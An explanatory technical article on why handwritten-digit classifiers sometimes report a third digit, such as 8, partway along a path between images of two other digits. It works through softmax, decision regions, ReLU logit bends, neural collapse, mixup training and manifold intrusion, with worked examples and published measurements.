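# Why a digit classifier can report a third digit between two others, and what that says about its internal representation

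## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one category from a fixed list. A digit classifier has ten categories, the handwritten digits 0 to 9, and learns them from examples that people have labelled. Researchers sometimes study a classifier by gradually changing one image into another and recording the label it assigns at each step. In some cases the label is a third digit for part of the way, although one would expect it to switch only once, from the starting digit to the final one.

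Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) came across a case of this in *xGEMs* while testing a method for explaining classifiers by example. They altered an image of a 5 in small steps until the classifier labelled it 7. The label changed from 5 to 8, then to 7. They write that the intermediate images look like a 7 to the human eye, and they interpret the result as a classifier bias towards 8. The observation takes up a few lines of an appendix. Most of the other evidence about the effect also comes from studies with a different aim.

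### From pixels to a label

Such experiments usually use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to *Categorical Perception* (2020). Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so the classifier's input is a list of 784 numbers.

The classifier is normally a neural network, a chain of layers in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) used a small network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100 and then 20 units, and ten outputs. The values the hidden units take for a given image are the hidden activations. The ten outputs are the logits, one raw score per digit, and each can be any number, positive or negative.

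A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total, so that the probability of an 8 is

p₈ = exp(o₈) / (exp(o₀) + exp(o₁) + … + exp(o₉))

where o₀ to o₉ are the ten logits. An online textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, has a worked example with three classes: logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the label that the classifier reports is simply the digit with the largest logit. The softmax probability of that digit is the classifier's confidence.

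The result depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number c to all ten multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and this factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Softmax therefore discards any information about the image that the overall level of the logits might carry. For example, if 8 has a logit of 2 and each of the other nine digits has −3, the confidence in 8 is about 94%. Lowering all ten logits by 52 puts 8 at −50 and the others at −55, but the confidence is still 94%.

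### Paths through the space of images

An image is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space, as is every pattern of random static. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, define a label's decision region as the set of all inputs that receive that label. The ten regions of a digit classifier fill the entire space, including the points that are static, and meet where the two highest logits tie.

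The simplest path between two images is the pixel blend. For parent digits A and B, the blend at position t is the image (1−t)A + tB, where t runs from 0 to 1. These blends form a straight line in pixel space, but they look like double exposures, with one digit fading out as the other fades in, so *Categorical Perception* rejects them as a way to make a smooth series of digits.

The alternative is a generated path, made with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. If we move gradually from one digit's code to another's and rebuild an image at each step, the strokes bend and shift, and the intermediate images are meant to look like something a person could have written.

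Joshi and colleagues also worked in a latent space, with codes of 100 numbers, but their path started from a single image, the 5, instead of running between two. The procedure changed the 5's code in small steps that lowered the sum of two penalties, one for straying from the original image and one for the classifier's failure to output 7. Because the classifier helped steer the path toward 7, it is odder that the label 8 came up along the way. The steering also makes the case a poor guide to what happens between two given images. Joshi and colleagues printed three such rows of digits. In two of them an 8 appeared between the other two digits, and in the third a lightly smudged 1 became an 8. They chose the images in their figures partly for the confidence of the predictions, so the rows don't show how common the effect is.

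A classifier does not always report a third digit between two others. *Bayes-TrEx* (2020) includes a series of generated digits in which the lower loop of an 8 shrinks into a stroke while the probability shifts from 8 to 9 in steps of a tenth. The method searches for images with prescribed probabilities, so the series proves only that a direct path from 8 to 9 exists for that classifier. An ordinary path might still pass through a third digit.

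The two kinds of path differ in how far they stray from real handwriting. Images of real digits occupy a tiny part of the 784-dimensional space, and researchers often picture that part as a thin curved surface, or manifold. An off-manifold input is unlike anything the process behind the training data would produce. *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) formalizes this by calling an input novel if the probability of drawing it as a training example is approximately zero. Many pixel blends probably meet this definition, and Swaminathan and Akgün also warn that interpolated images may not stay on the manifold. A generated path should stay closer to it, but how close depends on the generator, and Joshi and colleagues list their reliance on a generator as a limitation.

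### When a third digit counts as stable

*Neural Expansion* (2026) plots the label along straight lines between MNIST images of the same digit. Some lines keep one label throughout, while others cross several classes. Because labels can change several times even between two images of the same digit, a single third label between a 5 and a 7 needs no special explanation.

The interesting case is a stable third class, meaning a label that belongs to neither parent and holds over a continuous stretch of t. The label must also persist under finer sampling of that stretch and under small disturbances of the images in it. Each part of this definition can be measured.

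Swaminathan and Akgün provide a useful guide to how finely to sample t. To check whether a surface of images stayed inside one decision region, they refined it to a default spacing of half a grey level, averaged over the pixels. An MNIST pixel has 256 levels, so the parents differ by at most 255 at any pixel, and 510 equal steps of t keep neighbouring blends within half a level of each other at every pixel. If a label holds at every sampled point in an interval, it very likely holds throughout the interval, though the check covers only the sampled points.

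Bell and colleagues call an image (γ, σ)-stable if it keeps its label with probability at least γ when random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to its pixels. The image's γ-persistence is the largest noise level up to which this holds, and they mostly set γ to 0.7. In one test, they took an MNIST image of a 1 and drew 1,000 noisy copies at each of 100 noise levels. The label 1 was very stable. They then altered the same image slightly so that the network output 0, making it an adversarial image, and the label 0 did not persist under noise. A third digit's label should also be unstable if that digit occupies only a small part of the region around the path.

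Passing the noise test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because persistence measures roughly how far the region with a given label extends around a point, not whether the images in that region look like the digit. On the simplest network that Bell and colleagues tried, which had a single layer and an accuracy of about 87%, the adversarial images tolerated over six times as much noise as the natural ones. Fooling that network required such large changes that the altered images ended up deep inside the wrong region.

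The 8 that Joshi and colleagues reported is a candidate by this standard. They showed it in one row of intermediate images and did not sample more finely or add noise.

### Confidence and familiarity

A classifier can report 8 with 99% confidence without having found anything very like an 8. Softmax makes the ten probabilities sum to one whatever the input, and there is no eleventh option for "none of these". If the score for 8 is 6.8 higher than the scores of nine equal rivals, 8 gets 99%, whether because it scored well or because everything else scored badly.

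In the notation of *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), such a classifier models p(y | x, y ∈ F), the probability of label y for input x given that y belongs to the set F of familiar categories. The output does not show whether that condition is true. Google PAIR's interactive demonstration, *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, lets visitors draw on a digit classifier's input, and the classifier labels whatever they draw as a digit. Its example of the problem is a shoe labelled 2 with 100% confidence. *Manifold Mixup* gives a toy example that is more extreme, in which a network trained in the ordinary way on points along a two-dimensional spiral made a very confident prediction at every point of the input space.

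An exercise in Dive into Deep Learning suggests that a "none" option is missing. It adds one, with a fixed score of zero, to a softmax over two choices and has the reader work out the effect of shifting both choices' scores equally. The standard classifier gives 8 a probability of 94% for both sets of logits above. With a "none" option, that probability drops to about 84% when 8 is at 2 and the others are at −3. When 8 is at −50 and the others are at −55, practically all the probability goes to "none".

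In practice, adding such an option does not solve the problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and an extra class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice. They argue that confidence indicates which known label fits best, but people keep using it to judge whether the input belongs to any known class. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

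### Three explanations

The obvious explanation is that some images between the parents may really look like the third digit. For example, the strokes of two superimposed digits can close into loops and form something like an 8. If a blend lands on or near real examples of a third class, this is called manifold intrusion, and the classifier's label is reasonable. But in the 5–8–7 case, Joshi and colleagues remarked that their intermediate images looked like a 7, which counts against this explanation, although the remark is only their own impression of a single row.

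The third digit may instead be a default class, which the network reports for many unrelated inputs that give little evidence for any digit. Halfway along a blend, both parents are faint, but the network must still report a digit. Swaminathan and Akgün note that an untrained network with random weights predicts one class for almost every input. Bell and colleagues found something similar in trained networks, where a "background class" quite commonly emerged as they added noise. If this explanation is right, the same digit should appear between many different pairs of parents.

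The remaining possibility is that the third digit appears only because of the shape of the network's decision regions. Training constrains the network's predictions on and near the examples. Away from the data, as Google PAIR notes, its predictions are generally unconstrained, and separately trained networks give confident but different answers. A path from the 5s to the 7s might therefore cross a corner of the region for 8 in one network and miss it in another.

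These accounts can be true together. A default class is likely to have a large region, which many paths will cross, and a blend may look faintly like an 8 while also giving weak evidence for every digit. The geometric account is always trivially correct, since the label at any point depends on which decision region contains it. It competes with the other accounts only when it includes the claim that neither resemblance nor a default is involved.

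### What "reflects" can mean

People who see a result like 5–8–7 often conclude that the network internally represents the image as an 8. This claim has at least four meanings, which need very different evidence.

In its weakest sense, the claim that a label reflects the network's internal representation is trivially true. The network computes its logits from the last hidden layer, so any label reflects the activations there, including the label for the shoe that was classified as a 2.

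It may also mean that the third digit is decodable. The digit is decodable if a separate, simple classifier trained only on the hidden activations could recover "8" from them. Decodability adds little at the last layer, because the network's own output step already recovers the digit there. It is more informative at earlier layers, but even there the activations can contain information that the network doesn't use.

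A stronger claim is that the activations resemble those that real 8s produce. Even this doesn't prove that the network has "seen" an 8, because two inputs can look alike inside a network that has dropped whatever distinguishes them. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats', and a standard distance measure separated dogs from the familiar classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Inputs can also be similar inside a model without looking alike to a person. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes optimized images that look almost empty but are highly similar to a target in a model's representation. When the experimenters mixed such an image with a real picture of the target, the similarity often fell sharply before it recovered, so the two images had produced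 similar representations in different ways.

The most demanding meaning is that the features the network uses to identify real 8s also cause the 8 on the path. This can fail because of how the output is computed. If h is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, the logit of 8 is a weighted sum w₈·h plus a constant b₈, and it exceeds the logit of 5 whenever (w₈ − w₅)·h + (b₈ − b₅) is positive. Strong 8-like features in h would make this positive, but so would weaker features for 5 combined with a large enough b₈, and the label and confidence could be identical in both cases. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to change the features inside the network and check whether it still reports an 8.

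## Theory: how decision boundaries alone can produce a third class

A classifier does not need complicated decision regions to report a third digit between two others. This can happen even when every logit changes linearly along the path, so that its graph against t is a straight line. A network without hidden layers behaves this way on pixel blends, because each of its logits is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If oₖ(0) and oₖ(1) are the logits of digit k on the two parent images, its logit on the blend at position t is

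oₖ(t) = (1−t)·oₖ(0) + t·oₖ(1)

so the twenty logits at the two ends determine every label in between.

### Logits that follow straight lines

If the logits are linear in t, each digit has the largest logit on at most one interval of the path. Suppose 8 has the largest logit at two points. The logit of 8 minus the logit of any other digit is also linear in t, and it isn't negative at either point, so it can't be negative between them. 8 therefore has the largest logit everywhere between the two points. The same argument applies to every digit, so with ten digits the label can change at most nine times. If both parents have the same label, no other digit can appear between them.

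Suppose 5 has the highest logit at t = 0 and 7 has the highest at t = 1. The difference between any two logits is a straight line in t, so the logits of 5 and 7 cross exactly once, at a point t*. If the logit of 8 is not above theirs at t*, it is below the logit of 5 everywhere between 0 and t*, because it is also below it at t = 0. Likewise, it is below the logit of 7 everywhere between t* and 1. So 8 can beat both 5 and 7 somewhere only if it beats them at t*. If it does, it also beats them on an interval around t*, because the logits change continuously.

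With ten digits, the test applies to the eight that are not parents. At least one of them wins somewhere on the path exactly when one of them has the highest score at t*, though several may then win on different parts of the path.

For example, suppose the logit of 5 is 6−10t, the logit of 7 is −4+10t, the logit of 8 is constant at 3, and the other seven logits are too low to matter.

| t | Logit of 5 | Logit of 7 | Logit of 8 | Probability of 8 | Probability of 8, all logits doubled |
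|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −4 | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 79% | 96% |
| 0.7 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | −4 | 6 | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |

The parents' logits cross at t = 0.5, where both equal 1. The logit of 8 is higher there, so the classifier reports 8 around the midpoint, from t = 0.3 to t = 0.7. Doubling every logit doesn't change which one is largest, so the labels stay the same, but confidence at the midpoint rises from 79% to 96%. High confidence in a third digit may therefore be due only to the overall scale of the logits.

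The score for 8 never rises in this example. The network predicts 8 in the middle of the path because the scores for 5 and 7 are both low there, so those images need not look any more like an 8 than the parent images do. However, softmax uses only the differences between logits, so a second network could give identical labels and confidences with a score for 8 that did rise.

With linear logits, 8 can win between the parent images only if the network already scores 8 above 7 on the image of the 5, and 8 above 5 on the image of the 7. Because 8 leads 7 at t* but trails it at t = 1, and the gap between their logits is a straight line, 8 must also lead 7 at t = 0. Checking this condition takes only the logits of the two original images, but the condition isn't sufficient. If the logit of 8 were 0 everywhere instead of 3, 8 would still be in second place at both ends, but it would lose at the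 midpoint, where the logits of 5 and 7 are both 1.

### How hidden layers bend the path

Most classifiers have hidden layers, and in many of them each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that as long as no hidden unit switches on or off, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, because weighted sums of weighted sums are themselves weighted sums. The on–off patterns therefore divide the input space into flat-sided pieces, and within each piece every logit follows one linear formula. These pieces differ from decision regions, since the label can change inside a piece and many pieces can share a label. Along a pixel blend, each logit is a chain of straight segments whose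 slope can change only where a hidden unit switches.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding all the switching points on a line exactly. If the input to a unit changes linearly from q at the start to r at the end, it passes zero at a fraction −q/(r−q) of the way. The paper's example is a toy network of two units that assesses a loan applicant whose age rises from 20 to 30 while income rises from $30,000 to $50,000. The input to the first unit goes from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on one third of the way along. The input to the second goes from 4 to −2, so that unit switches off two thirds of the way along. These two points divide the line into three linear pieces. In a deeper network, the method repeats the calculation for the next layer inside each piece. With hidden layers of 100 and 20 units, the size that Bell and colleagues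 used, the first layer can create at most 101 pieces and the second can cut each of those into at most 21, for a maximum of 2,121.

This method also avoids the untested gaps that sampling leaves. The logits are linear inside each piece, so a digit that wins at both ends of a piece wins throughout it. An experimenter can use this to confirm that a third label holds over a whole stretch. Sotoudeh and Thakur studied a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along one line of inputs, they found a band of "strong left" within a stretch of "weak left", and a plot made from samples had missed the band. If the logits had been linear across the whole stretch, this band could not have existed, because the same label wins on both sides of it.

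Two hidden units are enough to produce a third digit where linear logits would not allow one. Suppose the parents' logits are still 6−10t and −4+10t, but the logit of 8 is 0 at both ends. If that logit were linear, it would stay at 0 and 8 would never win. With two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, t) and h₂ = max(0, t−0.5), the logit of 8 can instead be 6h₁ − 12h₂, which rises from 0 to 3 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. Then 8 wins from t = 0.375 to t = 0.625, again with 79% confidence in the middle.

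In the space of hidden activations (h₁, h₂), this path runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), then turns and ends at (1, 0.5). A straight line between the same endpoints would pass through (0.5, 0.25), where the logit of 8 is 0. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) has a larger example, in which two layers turn an interval of inputs into a path through a four-dimensional space.

The bend matters because the last step of a network, from the final hidden layer to the logits, is always linear. If the activations in that layer moved in a straight line, the logits would too. Let d(t) be the difference between the actual activations at t and the straight-line average of the activations at the two ends. The lead of 8 over 5 is then

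o₈(t) − o₅(t) = (its value on the straight line) + (w₈ − w₅)·d(t)

where w₈ and w₅ are the output weights of the two digits. If the twenty logits at the ends predict no third digit but one appears, this last term must be responsible.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) studied a network trained to classify photographs. They found a straight path between two images with the same label that crossed four other decision regions, although most such paths kept one label throughout. For every pair they tested, they also found an indirect path through pixel space that avoided other regions and kept the shared label throughout.

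Logits can also bend in networks without ReLU. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) used a network with smooth hidden units to tell ships from planes. Some hand-picked lines between images crossed its decision boundary several times, whereas two linear logits would allow at most one crossing per line. The network had only two classes, so this result shows that the logits bend but not that a third class can appear between two others.

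### Why a symmetric network has no third class

Neural collapse, a regularity that often appears in trained networks, points the other way. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training networks that already classified practically all their training images correctly, using seven datasets that included MNIST, with 5,000 images per digit. As training continued, the last-hidden-layer activations of all the training images in a class shrank towards their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the output weights of each class lined up with its mean.

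For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C−1), which gives the widest separation possible when all the angles are equal. For ten digits, the cosine is −1/9, or about −0.111.

Suppose the collapse is complete, every class mean has length 1, the output weights equal the class means, and there are no biases. Each digit's logit is then the dot product of its class mean and the activations. Halfway between the means of 5 and 7, the logits of 5 and 7 are both the average of 1 and −0.111, which is 0.444, and every other digit's logit is −0.111. Everywhere else on the straight line between the two means, either 5 or 7 has a logit above 0.444 and the other digits' logits are still −0.111, so no third digit can win anywhere on the line.

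Multiplying these logits by nine makes them easier to compare with the first example. The parents' logits become 9−10t and −1+10t, and all the others are −1. The parents' slopes are the same as before and the logit of 8 is still flat, but it is now 5 below the crossing point instead of 2 above it. The symmetric network also gives all nine wrong digits the same logit on an average 5, so 8 cannot be ahead of 7 as the linear case requires.

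For 8 to win, either the hidden path must bend or the symmetry must fail. The size of the necessary bend is easy to work out. Let m₅, m₇ and m₈ be the class means, and suppose that a blend multiplies the parents' contributions by a factor r and adds an amount s in the direction of 8:

h = r·(m₅ + m₇)/2 + s·m₈

The logit of 8 is s − r/9 and the logits of 5 and 7 are 4r/9 − s/9, so 8 wins when s is greater than r/2. If the parents' contributions are at full strength, the activations must move towards 8 by more than half the length of a class mean. If only a fifth of those contributions remain, they must move by more than a tenth of that length. A weak response therefore makes the label easier to change, but it can't produce a third digit without something else that favours that digit, because with s = 0 the logits of 5 and 7 remain higher than the logit of 8 however small r becomes.

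An imperfect symmetry can produce a third digit even on a straight hidden path. With unit-length means and matching weights, 8 beats both parents halfway between 5 and 7 when

cos(8,5) + cos(8,7) > 1 + cos(5,7)

where cos(8,5) is the cosine of the angle between the means of 8 and 5. Under neural collapse the left side is −0.222 and the right side is 0.889. If the means of 5 and 7 were instead at right angles and the mean of 8 lay midway between them, the two sides would be 1.41 and 1, and 8 would win.

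A bias can do the same without moving any class mean. Suppose we add a constant between 0.556 and 1.111 to the logit of 8 in the collapsed network. The network still labels all ten class means correctly, but it now outputs 8 midway between the two class means in each of the 36 pairs of other digits. This is about the simplest form a default class could take. Complete collapse would rule it out. In a derivation that Papyan and colleagues give for training with squared error, the biases only compensate for the position of the overall average and favour no class.

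However, much of this symmetry may not apply to pixel blends. Papyan and colleagues describe a collapse in the activations of training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that this collapse did not extend to test images for a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Papyan and colleagues did find that the labels of test images increasingly matched the nearest class mean. If that rule also held for blends, a blend labelled 8 would be nearer to the mean of the 8s than to any other class mean, though it could still be far from all of them.

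The calculation also assumes that a blend of two images produces the average of their activations. *Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examined where blends end up in the last hidden layer, using pictures of clothing and photographs of objects. In networks trained in the ordinary way, the area between the classes was noisy and full of blends from near the midpoint. The plots show where the activations fell among three classes at a time, but not how often the network chose a third class. They make it unsafe to assume that the activations follow a straight path as one image is blended into the other.

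Fisher and colleagues focused on networks trained with mixup, a method that adds blended images to the training data and blends their labels in the same proportions. They proved that in an idealized version of this training, where the output weights are symmetric and the activations can take any value, all the classes not involved in a blend have the same negative logit. Symmetric weights make the logits sum to zero, so if the other eight are negative, at least one of the two blended classes must have a positive logit, and a third class can't win. The real networks did not match this ideal exactly. Fisher and colleagues got closer to the observed pattern by shifting the ideal activations along the directions of the uninvolved classes, most strongly near the midpoint, and this barely increased the training loss. Even training on blends may therefore do little to prevent such shifts.

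### High confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved a theorem that may seem to explain confident third digits. If all the pixels of an image are multiplied by a growing number α, the image moves along a line that crosses a limited number of regions where the network is linear, and eventually stays in one of them. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the highest logit's lead over the others keeps growing and softmax pushes the confidence towards 100%. This happens for almost every starting image, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that last region.

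Pixel blends do not go in that direction. Each pixel of a blend lies between the values of the same pixel in the two parents, so a blend can never leave the permitted range of brightness. Its length as a vector of pixel values tends to shrink. For two parents of equal length, the midpoint has between 71% and 100% of that length, with the lower figure when their strokes don't overlap. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem "does not directly apply" to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The theorem also doesn't determine which class becomes dominant, so on a line that starts near a 5 it could be 5.

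Their experiments suggest that the limit can still matter at short range. They scaled up images of uniform random noise until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was only 1.5 for their ordinary MNIST network, compared with 8.1 for the network trained on CIFAR-10. When they clipped the scaled pixels to the permitted range, the MNIST network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the noise images. But scaling and clipping exaggerate contrast, while blending usually reduces it. On smoothed noise that they had not scaled up, the same network averaged only 46% confidence.

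A radial basis function network behaves differently far from the data, because it computes its scores from the distances between the input and the training images. Hein and colleagues proved that it assigns nearly equal confidence to all classes once the input is far enough from every training image. A very confident third digit from such a network would therefore mean that the blend was near at least some training images, which high confidence from a ReLU network does not guarantee.

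### Frequency and cause

In theory, a network's label can change far more often along a line than we should expect in practice. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) considers evenly spaced points on a line whose labels alternate at every step. Adding a fixed number of units to a shallow network corrects only a fixed number of points, but in a deep network it can correct a fixed fraction of all the points. A deep network can therefore make the label alternate a thousand times with a few dozen well-chosen units.

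Training is unlikely to find such arrangements by accident. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a network with 3n+4 units whose output is a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, which gives 1,024 teeth for 34 units. Adding a little random noise to its weights and biases destroyed most of the pattern. They also proved that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of linear pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. In their MNIST networks, lines through a blank image and a training digit had about one piece per unit at the start, and the number stayed close to that throughout training. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports similar results for networks with three hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each.

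Even so, a path can have many pieces in a large network. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted averages of about 2,600 to 14,000 pieces between a black image and a CIFAR-10 photograph, depending on the network. The slopes also varied from piece to piece. On short lines from an image to an adversarial version of it, they differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average.

The bends are probably spread unevenly along a blend. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) tracked networks along curves that pass through training images. After training, the linear pieces changed less often near these images than elsewhere on the curves. If the same is true of pixel blends, the logits bend more in the middle of the path than near the parents.

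These counts don't measure how often third digits appear. The slopes of the logits change with each new piece, but the same digit can have the highest logit across hundreds of pieces, and a third digit can have the highest logit even without a bend. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance in networks trained to resist adversarial images. If bends cause most third digits, those networks should report fewer third digits, but if runner-up scores or biases are the usual cause, there may be little difference.

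The logits are not enough to determine the cause either. The flat-score example and the two-unit network give the same logits at the midpoint, 1 for each parent and 3 for 8, although the score of 8 is constant in the first and rises from 0 in the second. A bias towards 8, a class mean for 8 that lies between those of 5 and 7, and a hidden path that bends towards 8 can each produce the label sequence 5, 8, 7. The bias would also put an 8 between many unrelated pairs of digits, while the position of the class mean would affect only certain pairs. A bend could affect many pairs or only certain ones, depending on how the hidden layers process faint and overlapping strokes.

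## Measurements on straight pixel blends: how often a third class appears, and how close blends come to real digits

Bends in the logits don't translate directly into third labels, so third labels have to be counted. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) did this in *mixup*, the paper that introduced training on blended images. They trained two networks of the same design on the CIFAR-10 photographs, one normally and one with mixup. They then blended random pairs of training images and called a prediction a "miss" if it matched neither parent's label. The network trained with mixup had fewer misses.

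A miss concerns a single blend, while a stable third class covers a stretch of the path. If m(t) is the share of pairs that miss at position t, the area under m between t = 0 and t = 1 is the average fraction of a path's length that has a third label. An area of 0.05 could mean that every path has a third-class stretch covering a twentieth of its length, or that one path in ten has a stretch covering half its length and the rest have none. The share of paths with a third label somewhere is at least the highest value of m.

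A miss count also doesn't include which label the classifier gave instead of the parents' labels, so we can't tell from it whether one class keeps coming up. With ten equally large classes, about a tenth of randomly drawn pairs share a label, so a count over all random pairs mixes same-class and different-class pairs, which need separate treatment.

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) plots how often the predicted label of a blend matches that of either parent, and matches become less common as the parents get further apart. The paper points out that a blend can fall among examples of another class or outside every class. Either could explain the drop in matches, and the plot doesn't separate the two cases.

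### Paths between two images of the same class

Most published measurements on straight paths use pairs of images with the same label, so they don't show how often a third label appears between a 5 and a 7. A change of label along a same-class path proves that the logits change nonlinearly, whereas a third label can appear between two different classes even if the logits change linearly. A network could therefore keep its label on every path from one 5 to another and still report an 8 on every path from a 5 to a 7.

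| Study | Images and network | What was counted | Share that kept the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Expansion* | MNIST digits, fully connected network | whole lines from a training image to a test image | 88.9% |
| *Neural Expansion* | MNIST digits, convolutional network | whole lines from a training image to a test image | 96.3% |
| Yousefzadeh and O'Leary | photographs of ships, network with two classes | whole lines between two test images | 89% |
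| Fawzi and colleagues | ImageNet photographs, CaffeNet | single random blends of two images | about 80% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. A line stays in class only if every blend on it does, so the share of lines that stay in class can't be higher than the share of single blends that do.

The figures for digits come from 100 test images per network, with each line checked at every hundredth of its length. They depend on how the network was trained. In another part of *Neural Expansion*, the share of same-digit lines between training images that kept their label rose from 39% to 82% over ten rounds of training. In a third experiment, the share was 78% for the ordinary fully connected network. Changing only the random starting weights made very little difference, with shares between 96.7% and 97.0% across five convolutional networks. The study also tested lines between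 different digits, but only for whether a single label held along the whole line, so those figures don't count third labels.

By these numbers, between 4% and 22% of the straight lines connecting two images of the same digit leave that digit's class. Third labels are probably more common on lines between different digits, because bends are not the only possible cause there.

Lines that keep their label tend to run through wide regions. *Neural Expansion* tested 100 such lines in an MNIST network by moving away from five points on each, in 20 random directions at right angles to the line, until the label changed. The median distance to a change was 1.39 times the length of the line. We would not expect the same result for a line chosen because its label changes, but the same procedure would work on a stretch labelled 8 and would show whether the line crosses the middle of that region or only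 a corner.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied a 12-layer network with 84% accuracy on ships and planes. For most pairs of images, both images lay far from the decision boundary, and the straight line between them crossed it once or not at all. Lines with several crossings were more common between test images than between training images. Each correctly labelled ship was joined to at least 220 others by straight lines that stayed within the ship class, and chains of such lines connected every pair of correctly labelled ships. The other 11% of ship-to-ship lines left the class, but "plane" was the only other class, so this figure doesn't measure how often a third class appears.

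Fawzi and colleagues also blended more than two images of the same class. Blends of five or more usually left the class, so the class regions are far from convex, even though blends of two usually stay inside. Blends of two may stay inside partly because of the direction in which blending moves an image. For two CIFAR-10 networks, they found the 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves most. About 60% of the length of an adversarial change lay in those directions, compared with 25% for a random change and only about 10% for the difference between two real images. Moving from one photograph to another therefore mostly changes the image in ways that have relatively little effect on the network.

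They also used indirect paths to connect real photographs to random noise that they had altered until the network gave it the same label as the photograph. The label stayed the same along each path, so a decision region can stretch without a break from ordinary photographs to images that look like static. Lying in the same connected region as the real 8s is therefore not evidence that a blend of a 5 and a 7 looks like an 8.

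Swaminathan and Akgün extended this work from paths to surfaces. They took four ImageNet photographs with the same label and tested the surface made of all their blends. The share of these surfaces that kept the label at every tested point ranged from 6.5% for one older convolutional network to 41.5% for a newer transformer. When a surface failed, they subdivided it and moved the mislabeled points back into the class, which let them complete all 6,000 surfaces. In networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, about 82% of the sampled points on the initial surfaces already had the right label, compared with 7% in adjusted networks with random weights. The places where blends leave a class are therefore more like dents in one large region than gaps between separate regions, at least for photographs and at the resolution they tested. But third labels can still appear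 between two classes when each class is one large region, as the linear case shows.

The frequency of third digits in one network may not carry over to another. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted decision regions in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* and found that changing a network's architecture visibly changes its boundaries. They also found that very narrow and very wide networks reproduce their boundaries well when retrained and have relatively few decision regions. If a third digit appears in one network but vanishes in a retrained copy, the blend's resemblance to that digit is an unlikely cause, since the images are the same. A third digit that persists across retrained copies is weaker evidence that resemblance is the cause, because very wide networks might all give the same blends the same label for reasons unrelated to how the blends look.

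### Mixup training and manifold intrusion

Mixup directly penalizes third labels. For an equal blend of a 5 and a 7, the training target is 50% for 5, 50% for 7 and 0% for 8. In the flat-score example of the theory section, the classifier gives 8 a probability of 79% at the midpoint and each parent about 11%. The training loss, which is the average of −log p over the two parents, is 2.24 there, while the lowest possible loss is 0.69. Training therefore pushes down the probability of 8 wherever the classifier reports an 8 between a 5 and a 7.

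Training on blends doesn't have to make the network a worse classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that mixup reduced one network design's error on CIFAR-10 test images from 5.6% to 4.2%. They also found that the mixup-trained network's outputs changed more slowly between training images, as one would expect if training on blends straightens the logits.

But mixup penalizes an answer of 8 even when the blend looks like an 8. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) raised this objection in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* and called the problem manifold intrusion. They show blends of handwritten digits that look close to an 8, including an equal mixture of a 1 and a 5, which mixup trains the network to call half 1 and half 5.

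The argument assumes that every valid image has exactly one correct label. Suppose a blend of two other digits coincides with a real 8. The original data require the label 8 for that image, but mixup requires a mixture of the other two labels. No function can give both outputs for the same image, so the network can't fit both the original images and the blends, and it underfits.

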